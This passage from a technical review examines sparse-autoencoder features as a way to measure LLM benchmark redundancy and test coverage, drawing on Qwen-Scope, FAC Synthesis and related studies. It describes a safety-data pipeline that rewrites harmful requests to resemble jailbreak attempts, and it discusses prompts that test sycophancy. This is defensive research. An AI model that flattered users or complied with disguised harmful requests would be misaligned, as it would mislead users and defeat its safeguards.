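The Qwen Team asked how many prompts a benchmark could lose without changing how it ranks models. *Qwen-Scope* gives two word problems as an example. In the GSM8K problem, the model has to find what percentage of a collection of thread is blue, and in the MATH problem, what percentage of a collection of socks is red. Both need the same calculation, so a model that solves one will probably solve the other, and the second problem adds little to a ranking.

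To measure this directly, the team took 26 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models from different stages of training and with different mixtures of training data. They compared the checkpoints' ranking on a random subset of $n$ prompts with their ranking on the full benchmark, using Kendall's $\tau$. This statistic is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The 26 checkpoints form 325 pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.9 means that 95% of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Writing $\tau_n$ for the average over random subsets of size $n$, the redundancy of a benchmark with $N$ prompts is

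$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tau_n$$

A high value means that small subsets give nearly the full ranking. Calculating it requires every checkpoint's result on every prompt. The feature redundancy score $\hat{R}(D)$ from the previous section needs only one pass through one model, so it could serve as a substitute that takes much less computation if it ranked benchmarks in the same order. Across 17 benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, code, multilingual ability and reasoning, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.85.

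### How much of the correlation could size explain?

Both measures tend to rise with the number of prompts, so they could be correlated even if features revealed nothing about redundancy.

The random error in a model's accuracy on a subset shrinks as the subset grows, so the quality of a ranking depends more on the number of prompts than on their share of the benchmark. Suppose 300 prompts are enough for a nearly correct ranking. That is half of a 600-prompt benchmark but only 5% of a 6,000-prompt one, so the larger benchmark will score as more redundant even if its prompts are just as varied.

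The feature score depends on size even more directly, through its factor $N/|F(D)|$, the number of prompts per activated feature. Its other factor, the average height of the coverage curve, is between 0.5 and 1, because a random subset containing a given share of the prompts has at least that chance of activating any given feature in the footprint. The height can therefore change the score by a factor of two at most, and any larger difference between benchmarks must come from $N/|F(D)|$. $N$ has no limit, but the footprint cannot contain more features than the dictionary. With a dictionary of 65,000 features, SuperGPQA's 26,529 questions could not score below about 0.2. With 50 active features per prompt, a benchmark of 1,000 questions could score as low as 0.01.

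*Qwen-Scope* contains two counterexamples to the idea that larger benchmarks are more redundant. GSM8K has 1,319 problems and MMLU-Redux has 3,000, yet GSM8K is more redundant on both measures. SuperGPQA is by far the largest of the three but has relatively low redundancy. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how redundant a benchmark is, but it could still have a strong effect despite a few exceptions. If one of the 17 benchmarks were twelve places away from its position by size and the others were ranked exactly by size, the rank correlation between size and redundancy would still be 0.81.

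Partial correlation, a standard way to remove the effect of a third variable, gives an idea of how much is at stake. If $a$ and $b$ are the two redundancy measures and $c$ is benchmark size, the correlation that remains is

$$\rho_{ab\mid c} = \frac{\rho_{ab}-\rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ac}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}}$$

The Qwen Team does not report how strongly either measure correlates with size. The table shows what would follow from several possible correlations, assuming the correlation is the same for both measures.

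| Correlation of each measure with size | Correlation that size alone would produce | What remains of the 0.85 after controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

Size could explain the whole result only if both measures correlated very strongly with it. If each correlation were 0.8, size would still explain most of the reported figure, but some real relationship between the two measures would remain.

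A direct test would draw the same number of prompts from each benchmark and repeat the comparison. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, ran this kind of control for a measure based on models' results. Their effective dimensionality estimates how many independent patterns of success and failure distinguish the models that took a benchmark. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that follows pattern $i$, then

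$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The measure Sha and Zhao use equals 1 if a single pattern explains all the differences between models, and 5 if five patterns contribute equally. When they cut six benchmarks to 300 tasks and 50 models each, the value for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 28.9 to 19.7, but the ranking of the six benchmarks stayed the same. A ranking by feature redundancy might also survive such cuts, but the published results don't show whether it would.

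### Overlap between benchmarks

Features can also show whether two benchmarks test similar things. *Qwen-Scope* defines the share of one benchmark's footprint that another also activates as

$$\mathrm{overlap}(D_1,D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1)\cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}$$

MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features, but GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. This fits their content, since MATH's competition problems involve the school arithmetic in GSM8K and much else. The programming benchmarks also overlap heavily with one another. Two broad knowledge benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, activate 56% to 68% of the features of TheoremQA, which has questions on applying theorems.

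Benchmark size also affects the overlap. The number of shared features is the same in both directions, so the two percentages imply that MATH's footprint is about six times as large as GSM8K's. MATH also has nearly four times as many test problems, and a larger benchmark will tend to activate more of a smaller one's features even if their subjects are unrelated. Comparing equal numbers of prompts would reduce this effect. When Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of benchmarks in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, they drew equal numbers of questions from both benchmarks in each pair 1,000 times and averaged the results.

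The Qwen Team then asked whether benchmarks with overlapping features also give models similar scores. They divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint, so that each pair of benchmarks had a single overlap value. Across the 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, the correlation between feature overlap and score similarity was 0.68, or 0.61 by rank.

A checkpoint with more training tends to do better on everything, so even unrelated benchmarks have similar scores. To correct for this, the team used MMLU as a stand-in for general ability and removed its effect from the score similarities with the partial-correlation formula. The correlation with feature overlap rose to 0.76, or 0.71 by rank. It should have fallen if shared features only reflected general ability. But even a correlation of 0.76 leaves over 40% of the variation in score similarity unexplained, and the 28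 pairs are not independent observations, since each benchmark appears in seven of them.

Question format may be another common cause of feature overlap and score similarity. Wu and colleagues compared 89 benchmarks using 32 models and found high score correlations almost everywhere, partly because benchmarks shared a format such as multiple choice. The Qwen Team reads features at the last token of each prompt, where a shared format could easily activate the same features. Both studies found that programming benchmarks differed from the rest, though Wu and colleagues found this with a method that doesn't use autoencoders and is based on how well models predict selected passages of ordinary text.

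Score similarity also depends on which models are compared. In a selected group of 188 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Among all 4,576 models in their data, it was about +0.5, and they attribute the reversal to differences in model size. Feature overlap is calculated from the prompts and a single model, so it would be the same for both groups and could not have predicted both correlations. The result for the Qwen Team's 26 checkpoints may not hold for models from other developers.

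### Ranking models and finding failures

*Qwen-Scope* recommends dropping GSM8K from a suite that already contains MATH, on the grounds that this would lose little information for distinguishing models. That may be good advice for a team that must rank dozens of checkpoints with little compute. The Qwen Team limits its redundancy measure to this purpose and notes that high redundancy does not make a benchmark bad.

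A tester looking for failures would care about the features that the benchmarks don't share. If MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features, dropping GSM8K from a suite of the two would leave the other 37% uncovered. Some of these features may represent only the names and household objects in school word problems. But such details can matter. Bohacek and colleagues found that giving the characters in a logic problem Arabic names made one model less accurate.

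Ranking models also doesn't reveal failures that they all share. If every checkpoint gives a dangerous answer to the same five prompts, removing those prompts doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and a developer keeps a random 100 because they reproduce the full ranking almost perfectly. There is a 59% chance that the developer has dropped all five.

Models with nearly equal overall scores can still differ in specific ways. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, on about 80 million words of text. The 7-billion-parameter versions predicted the text almost equally well, with perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80 per word (lower is better). Tjuatja and Neubig trained a sparse autoencoder on representations of each word in context, combined with the probability that each model gave the word. Its features picked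 out particular kinds of formatting and sentence structure where one model did clearly better. A ranking by overall score would have missed these differences, though they were in predicting words, not in giving harmful answers.

A benchmark can also cover many subjects but rank models in much the same order on each. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, yet Sha and Zhao found an effective dimensionality of only 1.1 across them, so models that did well in one subject did well in nearly all. Most of the subjects are therefore redundant for ranking models, but a tester who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous medical advice still needs the medical questions. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) takes a similar view of tests for AI systems that act in the physical world, arguing that a highly redundant benchmark can still be valuable because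 it represents abilities that other benchmarks also test.

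## How are prompts written for features that no test activates?

Two published systems generate text for uncovered features: FAC Synthesis, from *Less is Enough*, and the safety-data pipeline in *Qwen-Scope*. Both list the target features that the existing data do not activate, then give each feature's description to a language model, the generator, and prompt it to write text that fits. They then run each candidate through the model and its autoencoder, and keep it if the target feature is active.

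Suppose no test activates the feature for forged documents, as in the worked example above, and the generator writes ten questions about forged documents. If four of them activate the feature, the loop keeps some or all of the four, and the feature is now covered. If none does, the loop alone can't show whether the description is wrong, the generator wrote poor candidates, or hardly any prompt activates the feature.

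### FAC Synthesis

*Less is Enough* uses its loop to produce training data for several tasks, including a classifier that detects toxic requests. The classifier's reference corpus was 8,637 examples from a public collection of helpful conversations and red-teaming attempts. The dictionary has about 65,500 features from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, and by default the same model is also the generator.

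Let $g_f(x)$ be the highest activation of feature $f$ on text $x$, ignoring the chat template, and let $\delta$ be the activation threshold. The algorithm is as follows:

1. List the missing features $R_{\mathrm{miss}}$, as defined above.
2. For each missing feature $f$, give the generator the feature's description and ask for $n$ candidates.
3. Measure $g_f$ on each candidate. Set aside the one with the highest value, $x_f^+$, and the one with the lowest, $x_f^-$.
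4. Show the generator this contrastive pair together with the description, and ask for $m$ new candidates.
5. Discard every new candidate with $g_f(x) \le \delta$. Rank the others by activation and keep the top few.
6. Pool the candidates kept for all the missing features.

The contrastive pair adds information that the description lacks. For example, one feature in the paper is described as active on questions about cheating in exams, which doesn't specify whether it responds to the subject, to a request for help or just to the word "test". If the generator is given two texts written from the same description, one of which activates the feature far more strongly, it can imitate whatever made the difference. But if no candidate in the first batch activates the feature, both examples have an activation of zero and the pair doesn't help, so this step is least useful for the features that are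 hardest to activate.

The researchers measured the pair's contribution by comparing the full method with a one-step version that prompts the generator without the pair. The table shows the share of missing features that each version activated.

| Task | Missing features | Version | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | One-step | 69.6% | 41.1% | 31.8% |
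| | | Two-step | 81.8% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Judging helpfulness | 312 | One-step | 76.6% | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| | | Two-step | 87.8% | 52.2% | 42.0% |
| Instruction following | 2,004 | One-step | 85.2% | 56.7% | 47.4% |
| | | Two-step | 91.4% | 61.6% | 52.9% |

The two-step version did better throughout, but on toxicity detection much of its advantage came from weak activations. It covered 26 more features than the one-step version at a threshold of 0, but only 10 more at a threshold of 1. It also uses an extra batch of candidates for every feature, and a tester might gain as much from an extra batch of one-step attempts.

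*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends ignoring activations below a minimum threshold. Larger activations go with greater similarity between the model's activation vector and the feature's encoder weights, so a small value probably means that the feature has not detected anything. FAC Synthesis sets its threshold, $\delta$, to zero by default, so it accepts any positive activation. Raising $\delta$ makes the filter stricter but can also shorten the list of missing features. At 4.0, the highest value tested, too few missing features remained to produce a useful dataset.

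The process can be repeated. After training a model on the first set of synthetic examples, the researchers looked for missing features again and found 113. A second set of synthetic examples activated 72 of them, or 63.7%.

### Qwen-Scope's safety pipeline

The Qwen Team used Qwen3-8B and a dictionary of about 65,000 features at layer 30. To see which safety features lacked examples, they ran a sample of WildJailbreak through the model. WildJailbreak is a safety-training corpus of harmful and benign requests, some direct and some disguised. The team gave the highest priority to target features that the sample never activated.

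The generator, GPT-4, turns each description into a direct request. It then rewrites the request to resemble real attempts to get around a model's safeguards, without changing its intent. Each request is labeled harmful or benign based on its risk category. Another model, usually GPT-3.5, writes the response that Qwen should learn to give, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a normal helpful answer if it is benign. The benign examples are meant to keep Qwen from learning to refuse everything near a dangerous subject.

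The last stage keeps a request in the dataset only if its target feature is active on at least one token, however relevant the wording looks. This check does not use the judge model. Because a rewrite can drift from the original meaning, an optional filter checks for changes of intent or risk category.

The resulting data activated 99.74% of the target features. Natural sampling, which draws more examples from the existing safety corpus, raised coverage only slowly because few examples activate the rarer features. Unguided synthesis, in which a model writes safety prompts without being given target features, left a substantial share of the targets uncovered with the same budget.

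### Why near-full coverage is partly built in

The pipeline's filter and its coverage score apply the same test, an activation above zero on any token. A single success is enough to cover a feature, however many candidates failed. If each candidate has a probability $p$ of activating its target, and the generator makes $m$ independent attempts, the chance of covering the feature is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

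If each candidate prompt has a probability $p = 0.2$ of passing the filter, 20 independent attempts give a 98.8% chance that at least one passes. Near-full coverage could therefore reflect accurate prompt writing or just many attempts. The share of candidates that pass the filter would distinguish the two.

Natural sampling and unguided synthesis don't have this advantage. A budget that counts only finished examples omits the candidates the filter discarded. A fairer comparison would generate a large pool of unguided prompts, keep those that activate new target features, and measure how much of the gap remained.

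The 99.74% is still a real result, because the prompts do activate the features. Programmers select tests in the same way when they keep an automatically generated test because it executes a new line. But the figure is not evidence that the prompts match their descriptions, because the calculation does not include that check. The Qwen Team calls coverage a proxy that does not guarantee better behaviour, and it measured the effect on trained models separately.

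The filter may also discard some of the prompts that a tester most needs. If the wording of a harmful request keeps the model from representing it as harmful, the safety feature may stay inactive. The loop will then reject the request as a miss, although the model might be especially likely to answer it. FAC Synthesis narrows the selection further by preferring the strongest activations, which probably come from the clearest examples. A tester could run the rejected candidates as well with little extra effort, because the generator has already written them.

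### Steering as an alternative

Bohacek and colleagues suggest two ways to create test data for underrepresented features, though they did not try either. One is to prompt a language model with feature descriptions, as above. The other is steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d_f$ to the model's activation vector $h$ while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_f$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering does not require a description, so a wrong description cannot mislead the generator.

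However, the text that a feature produces may differ from the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to represent war as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Steering with it could produce text about actual wars, which might not activate it. To find out, a tester would need to run the steered text through the model again without steering.

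Steering can also make text less fluent. In a separate experiment on reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team first tried to steer a model towards better answers. They abandoned this partly because of the risk to fluency, and instead used steering only to produce examples of behaviour the model should avoid.

### Wrong descriptions and single words

If a description is wrong, the generator writes about the wrong thing. *Less is Enough* tested this by replacing 20% of its feature summaries with those of randomly chosen features. Coverage on the toxicity task fell from 81.8% to 70.6%, a loss of 24 features. Truncating 20% of the summaries reduced coverage only to 79.0%.

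Wrong summaries reduce coverage less than one might expect. If 20% of the 214 missing features had a wrong summary, that is about 43 features, of which about 35 would normally have been covered. Roughly 11 of them must have been covered anyway, by prompts about something else. This happens easily at a threshold of zero, where any activation counts. A covered feature may therefore have been activated by a prompt unrelated to its description.

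Testers can check descriptions before using them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model use a description to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual levels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead have a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. A description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average. This test is lenient because any margin is enough, but descriptions based on both the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes passed for only 67% of the features they sampled at one type of location in Gemma 2 2B. Adding neutral prompts to the synthesis loop would provide the same control. If the neutral prompts activate the feature as often as the targeted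 ones do, the description is not a useful guide.

A feature can also respond to a word even though its description refers to a meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text with no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. These percentages may not apply to a whole dictionary, because comparing two kinds of text tends to select features that respond to words common in only one of them.

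FAC Synthesis can have this problem because its generator is given the passages that activate a feature as well as the summary, and can copy words from them. One feature is active on the phrase "Sure, I'd" and close variants. GPT-4o-mini classified it as relevant to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, on the grounds that the phrase shows willingness to comply. In the prompt written for this feature, an art historian states an opinion about AI-generated images and asks the model to act as if it were saying "Sure, I'd be happy to agree". The phrase alone could account for the activation, so the activation is not evidence that the prompt tests sycophancy, though the prompt may still be a reasonable test of it.

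Ma and colleagues' methods would also help here. A tester can put the phrase into an unrelated text, such as a recipe, and see whether the feature still activates. Rewording the prompt to leave out the phrase shows whether the feature responds to anything else in the prompt.

### Telling untested features from unreachable ones

Some features will remain inactive after many attempts. A feature is untested if a realistic prompt could activate it but the suite doesn't contain one, and unreachable if no realistic prompt would activate it. Testers can add realistic prompts only for untested features.

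The easiest check is whether any known text activates the feature. In FAC Synthesis, some text always does, because a feature counts as missing only if the reference corpus activates it. Text can therefore activate the 39 toxicity features that the two-step version failed to cover, and the failure comes from the generator or the descriptions. A tester could fill these gaps by using the activating passages from the reference corpus as prompts, or as examples for writing new ones. The same is true of any feature whose description comes from activating passages. Choosing targets by description tends to exclude dead features, which may help explain why *Qwen-Scope* came so close to 100%.

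The passage that activates a feature may not resemble anything a user would type. For example, a feature for the opening words of an assistant's reply may be active only when the model begins its reply with those words. To cover such a feature without putting those words in the prompt, a tester would have to count activations on the reply too.

If no known text activates a feature, a larger sample may help, or one closer to the autoencoder's training data, as Paulo and colleagues found. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the feature's direction instead. They multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to predict its next token, which shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. A language model then writes a description from those tokens, without any activating text. Using descriptions based on a feature's output, they found inputs that activate some Gemma 2 features that had seemed dead.

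Other features are inactive because of how the autoencoder was trained. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many of them to a large average $\mu$ that all the activation vectors share. This average adds the same amount, $w_i \cdot \mu$, to the encoder's result for feature $i$ on every input. If the amount is strongly negative, the feature is dead from the start. In a model of proteins, about 75% of features were dead by the end of ordinary training, but correcting for the average left almost none dead. A feature dead from the start has learned nothing, so its inactivity is not evidence about the test suite.

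*Tokenized SAEs* describes a way to recognise dead features by comparing each feature's encoder and decoder weights. These match at the start of training and stay nearly identical only if the feature is dead. The check would not work for the autoencoder in *Less is Enough*, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights.

A tester can also search directly for text that activates the feature. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for doing this on 205 features from dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models. Prompting a capable language model produces natural text, while methods that use the tested model's internal signals find stronger activations but produce less natural text. If a search finds an ordinary sentence that activates the feature, the feature was merely untested. If it finds only garbled text, the feature may be unreachable in normal use, although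 an attacker could still activate it. Graham and colleagues note that when a search succeeds by inserting one word, this suggests that the feature responds to that word.

No number of failures proves that a feature is unreachable. If 100 independent prompts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of prompts written in the same way would succeed. A different kind of prompt might do better. Reporting such features separately would be more accurate than dropping them from the total. Suppose a suite covers 1,940 of 2,000 target features, and 45 of the other 60 have no known activating text. Coverage is 97.0% if all 45 are reachable and 99.2% if none is. The remaining 15 are definite gaps, since some text is known to activate them.

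### Turning the prompts into tests

Both research groups built their systems to produce training data. Bohacek and colleagues define a benchmark as inputs, reference answers and a scoring function, and the synthesis loop reliably supplies only the inputs.

*Qwen-Scope* nearly supplies the reference answers, since its labels indicate whether the model should refuse or help. To use its prompts as tests, a developer would run them on the model and have a person or another model judge whether each reply was a refusal. The developer would also need to check the labels, because a helpful answer to a benign request mislabelled as harmful would count as a failure. Activations cannot show whether a label is correct, because a feature for poisons, for instance, might be active both on a request to harm someone and on a parent's question about household chemicals. A developer who has already trained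 the model on these prompts would need new ones for testing, since the model may have memorised the answers.

The toxicity examples in *Less is Enough* need more work before they can test a chatbot, because they are labeled only as toxic. That is enough to test a classifier but does not specify how a chatbot should respond. The sycophancy examples are closer to finished tests because they follow the format of an existing evaluation. Each has a user with a stated opinion, a question, two possible answers, and a key that shows which answer agrees with the user. One prompt is still not enough to show sycophancy, since a model that agrees with the art historian might give the same answer whoever asks. A tester would also have to ask the question as someone with the opposite opinion and see whether the answer changes.

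## Is the feature dictionary a sound list of things to test?

Everyone who measures code coverage for the same program starts from the same lines, but a feature dictionary comes from a training run, and another run on the same model can produce a different one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divide into smaller ones). Coverage would be easy to interpret if features were canonical, but experiments provide evidence against all three properties. They also show that a feature can stay inactive on text that fits its description.

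### Different training runs, different features

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairs with the highest average cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point the same way, about 0 if they are unrelated). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

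Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement between runs fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than those with a top-$k$ rule, which *Qwen-Scope* uses.

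Two dictionaries trained with different seeds could give the same coverage percentage but different lists of gaps. Suppose each has 2,000 target features and a test suite covers 85% of them, leaving 300 gaps. If 30% of the gaps in the first dictionary have a counterpart in the second, at most 90 can appear on both lists, because the other 210 have no close equivalent. The real overlap may be smaller, because Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features were the least likely to be shared, and a suite is most likely to miss rare features.

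More training data makes the learned features more consistent, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. The share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. The 5-million-token autoencoder still preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that the list of features has settled. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on ever more data converge on the same features, provided that only one set of features minimises the loss and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss having many local optima. If they are right, training may not find the best set of features even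 if there is only one.

The disagreement may be less serious than the matching figures suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that the features of different dictionaries span similar spaces, and Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and fall into groups that reappear from run to run. Two dictionaries could then be dividing much the same space into different features. A tester who counted groups of related features instead of single ones would get a list of gaps that depended less on the seed.

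### Splitting one feature into several

The tester, or whoever published the dictionary, chooses its size, and that size changes what counts as one feature. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

A larger dictionary also contains new features. To distinguish these from features that repeat what a smaller dictionary already represents, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Reconstruction improved if the smaller dictionary had lacked that information and got worse if the combined dictionary represented the same thing twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction. A dictionary of 1,536 features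 had 657 with no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Splitting changes both the numerator and the denominator of coverage. If a suite covers $c$ of $n$ target features, and one of the covered features splits into $m$ parts of which the suite activates $j$, coverage goes from $c/n$ to

$$\frac{c-1+j}{n-1+m}$$

For example, a small dictionary might have ten target features, and a test suite might cover eight of them. In a larger dictionary, the feature for forged documents splits into five features, one each for forged passports, prescriptions, diplomas, bank statements and contracts, while the other nine stay the same.

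| Prompts on forged documents in the suite | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | 8/10 = 80% | 12/14 = 85.7% |
| Passports only | 8/10 = 80% | 8/14 = 57.1% |
| None | 8/10 = 80% | 8/14 = 57.1% |

If the suite covers only forged passports, the larger dictionary exposes four gaps that the smaller one hid, which is useful to a tester. If the suite has no prompts on forgery, the larger dictionary counts that single omission five times. If the suite covers all five kinds of forgery, switching to the larger dictionary raises coverage although the suite is the same. A subject therefore counts for more in the total when the autoencoder divides it more finely, and that division depends on what lowers the training loss, not on how much harm a failure would cause.

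Larger dictionaries also merge features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. A test suite with a blue circle, a red square and a green triangle covers 100% of the small dictionary but 33% of the larger one.

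Leask and colleagues looked for merged features in a real dictionary by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic units. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, fame, astronomy, electricity, German, and words that start with a capital E. The units accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Still, when given descriptions of a feature's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

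A merged feature has an advantage for measuring coverage. If the dictionary had a single feature for red noses, a tester would see that the clown in the neuron-coverage example was untested. But testers cannot choose which combinations get their own feature.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several autoencoder sizes and use whichever suits the task, but they offer no way to tell in advance which size that will be. Published quality scores don't settle the choice either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard suite for rating autoencoders, and concludes that researchers should not use two of them. At some settings, both gave worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin also compared four variants of one design that differed in a single setting. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants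 by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Ghosh and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether features are reproducible.

### General features that miss specific cases

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers switched off this second feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they removed only the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The specific feature had taken over the general one's role for that word, an effect the researchers call absorption.

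Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let the two concepts have perpendicular directions $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$, each of length 1. Without absorption, the autoencoder represents "short" with two features, each with an activation of 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. With absorption, it can use one feature with the direction $(d_S + d_{\text{short}})/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. Under a top-$k$ rule, absorption instead frees one of the $k$ active places for another feature.

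Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" does with "starts with S", the general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was present. They then tested hundreds of language-model autoencoders and found absorption in all of them, with more in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measurements concern spelling, where it is easy to tell which words a feature should respond to. Nobody knows how often safety features have such gaps, but the cause applies to any general concept with common special cases.

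Absorption can create a false gap in a coverage calculation. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for requests about chemical weapons and a specific feature for sarin that has absorbed it. If a suite's only prompts about chemical weapons concern sarin, the general feature would count as uncovered, even though the suite does test a request about chemical weapons. Absorption can also hide a real gap when a judge model selects the features to test. If the absorbing feature's description mentions only a word, as the one for "short" does, the judge could reject the feature as irrelevant to safety. The general feature could then count as covered even if the suite had no prompts for the absorbed case, and the list would not show the omission.

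### Features that miss similar text

Absorption is one reason a feature can fail to activate on text that seems to fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such failures regardless of cause. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, without describing the feature, and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They examined 1,347 features with high interpretability scores from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

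Poor imitations could have caused these failures, so people compared 62 of the failed passages with the originals, without knowing which passages had failed. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from text that activates the feature, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million. At an average sensitivity of 0.86, a suite with exactly one suitable prompt for each of 2,000 target features would still leave about 280 of them inactive, and they would be counted as uncovered. More prompts per feature would remove most of these false gaps, but a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 would have a 51% chance of staying inactive on three independent prompts about its subject.

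Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that rare features in top-$k$ autoencoders often fail to activate on a paraphrase of a text that activates them. They counted features as rare if they were active 0.5% to 5% of the time. In GPT-2, the sensitivity of these features averaged 0.645 when the autoencoder kept 32 features per token ($k = 32$) and 0.497 when it kept 128. The size of the dictionary made little difference. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell, so a developer who tuned $k$ for reconstruction would make rare features less reliable.

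Paraphrasing a text can switch a feature off because only the $k$ highest-scoring features count as active. A change of wording shifts every feature's score slightly, so a feature just above the cut-off can drop below it even if the text still expresses the same concept. Features nearest the cut-off disappeared in 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues then added a training objective so that the original text's active features still rank above those that would displace them on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points with little loss elsewhere.

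The two studies disagree about what makes features insensitive. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity when more features were active. Huang and colleagues found almost no effect of dictionary size, and lower sensitivity when more features were active. They used different autoencoders and different kinds of rewording, so a tester can't infer a dictionary's sensitivity from its settings and would have to measure it. Neither study covers the rarest features. Tian and colleagues only tested features with at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and Huang and colleagues excluded features active less than 0.5% of the time from their averages. The average feature in the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for Qwen3-8B is active on about one token in 1,300, which is below that 0.5% cutoff.

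These failures occur without anyone intending them, but people can also craft inputs that mislead feature readings.

### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

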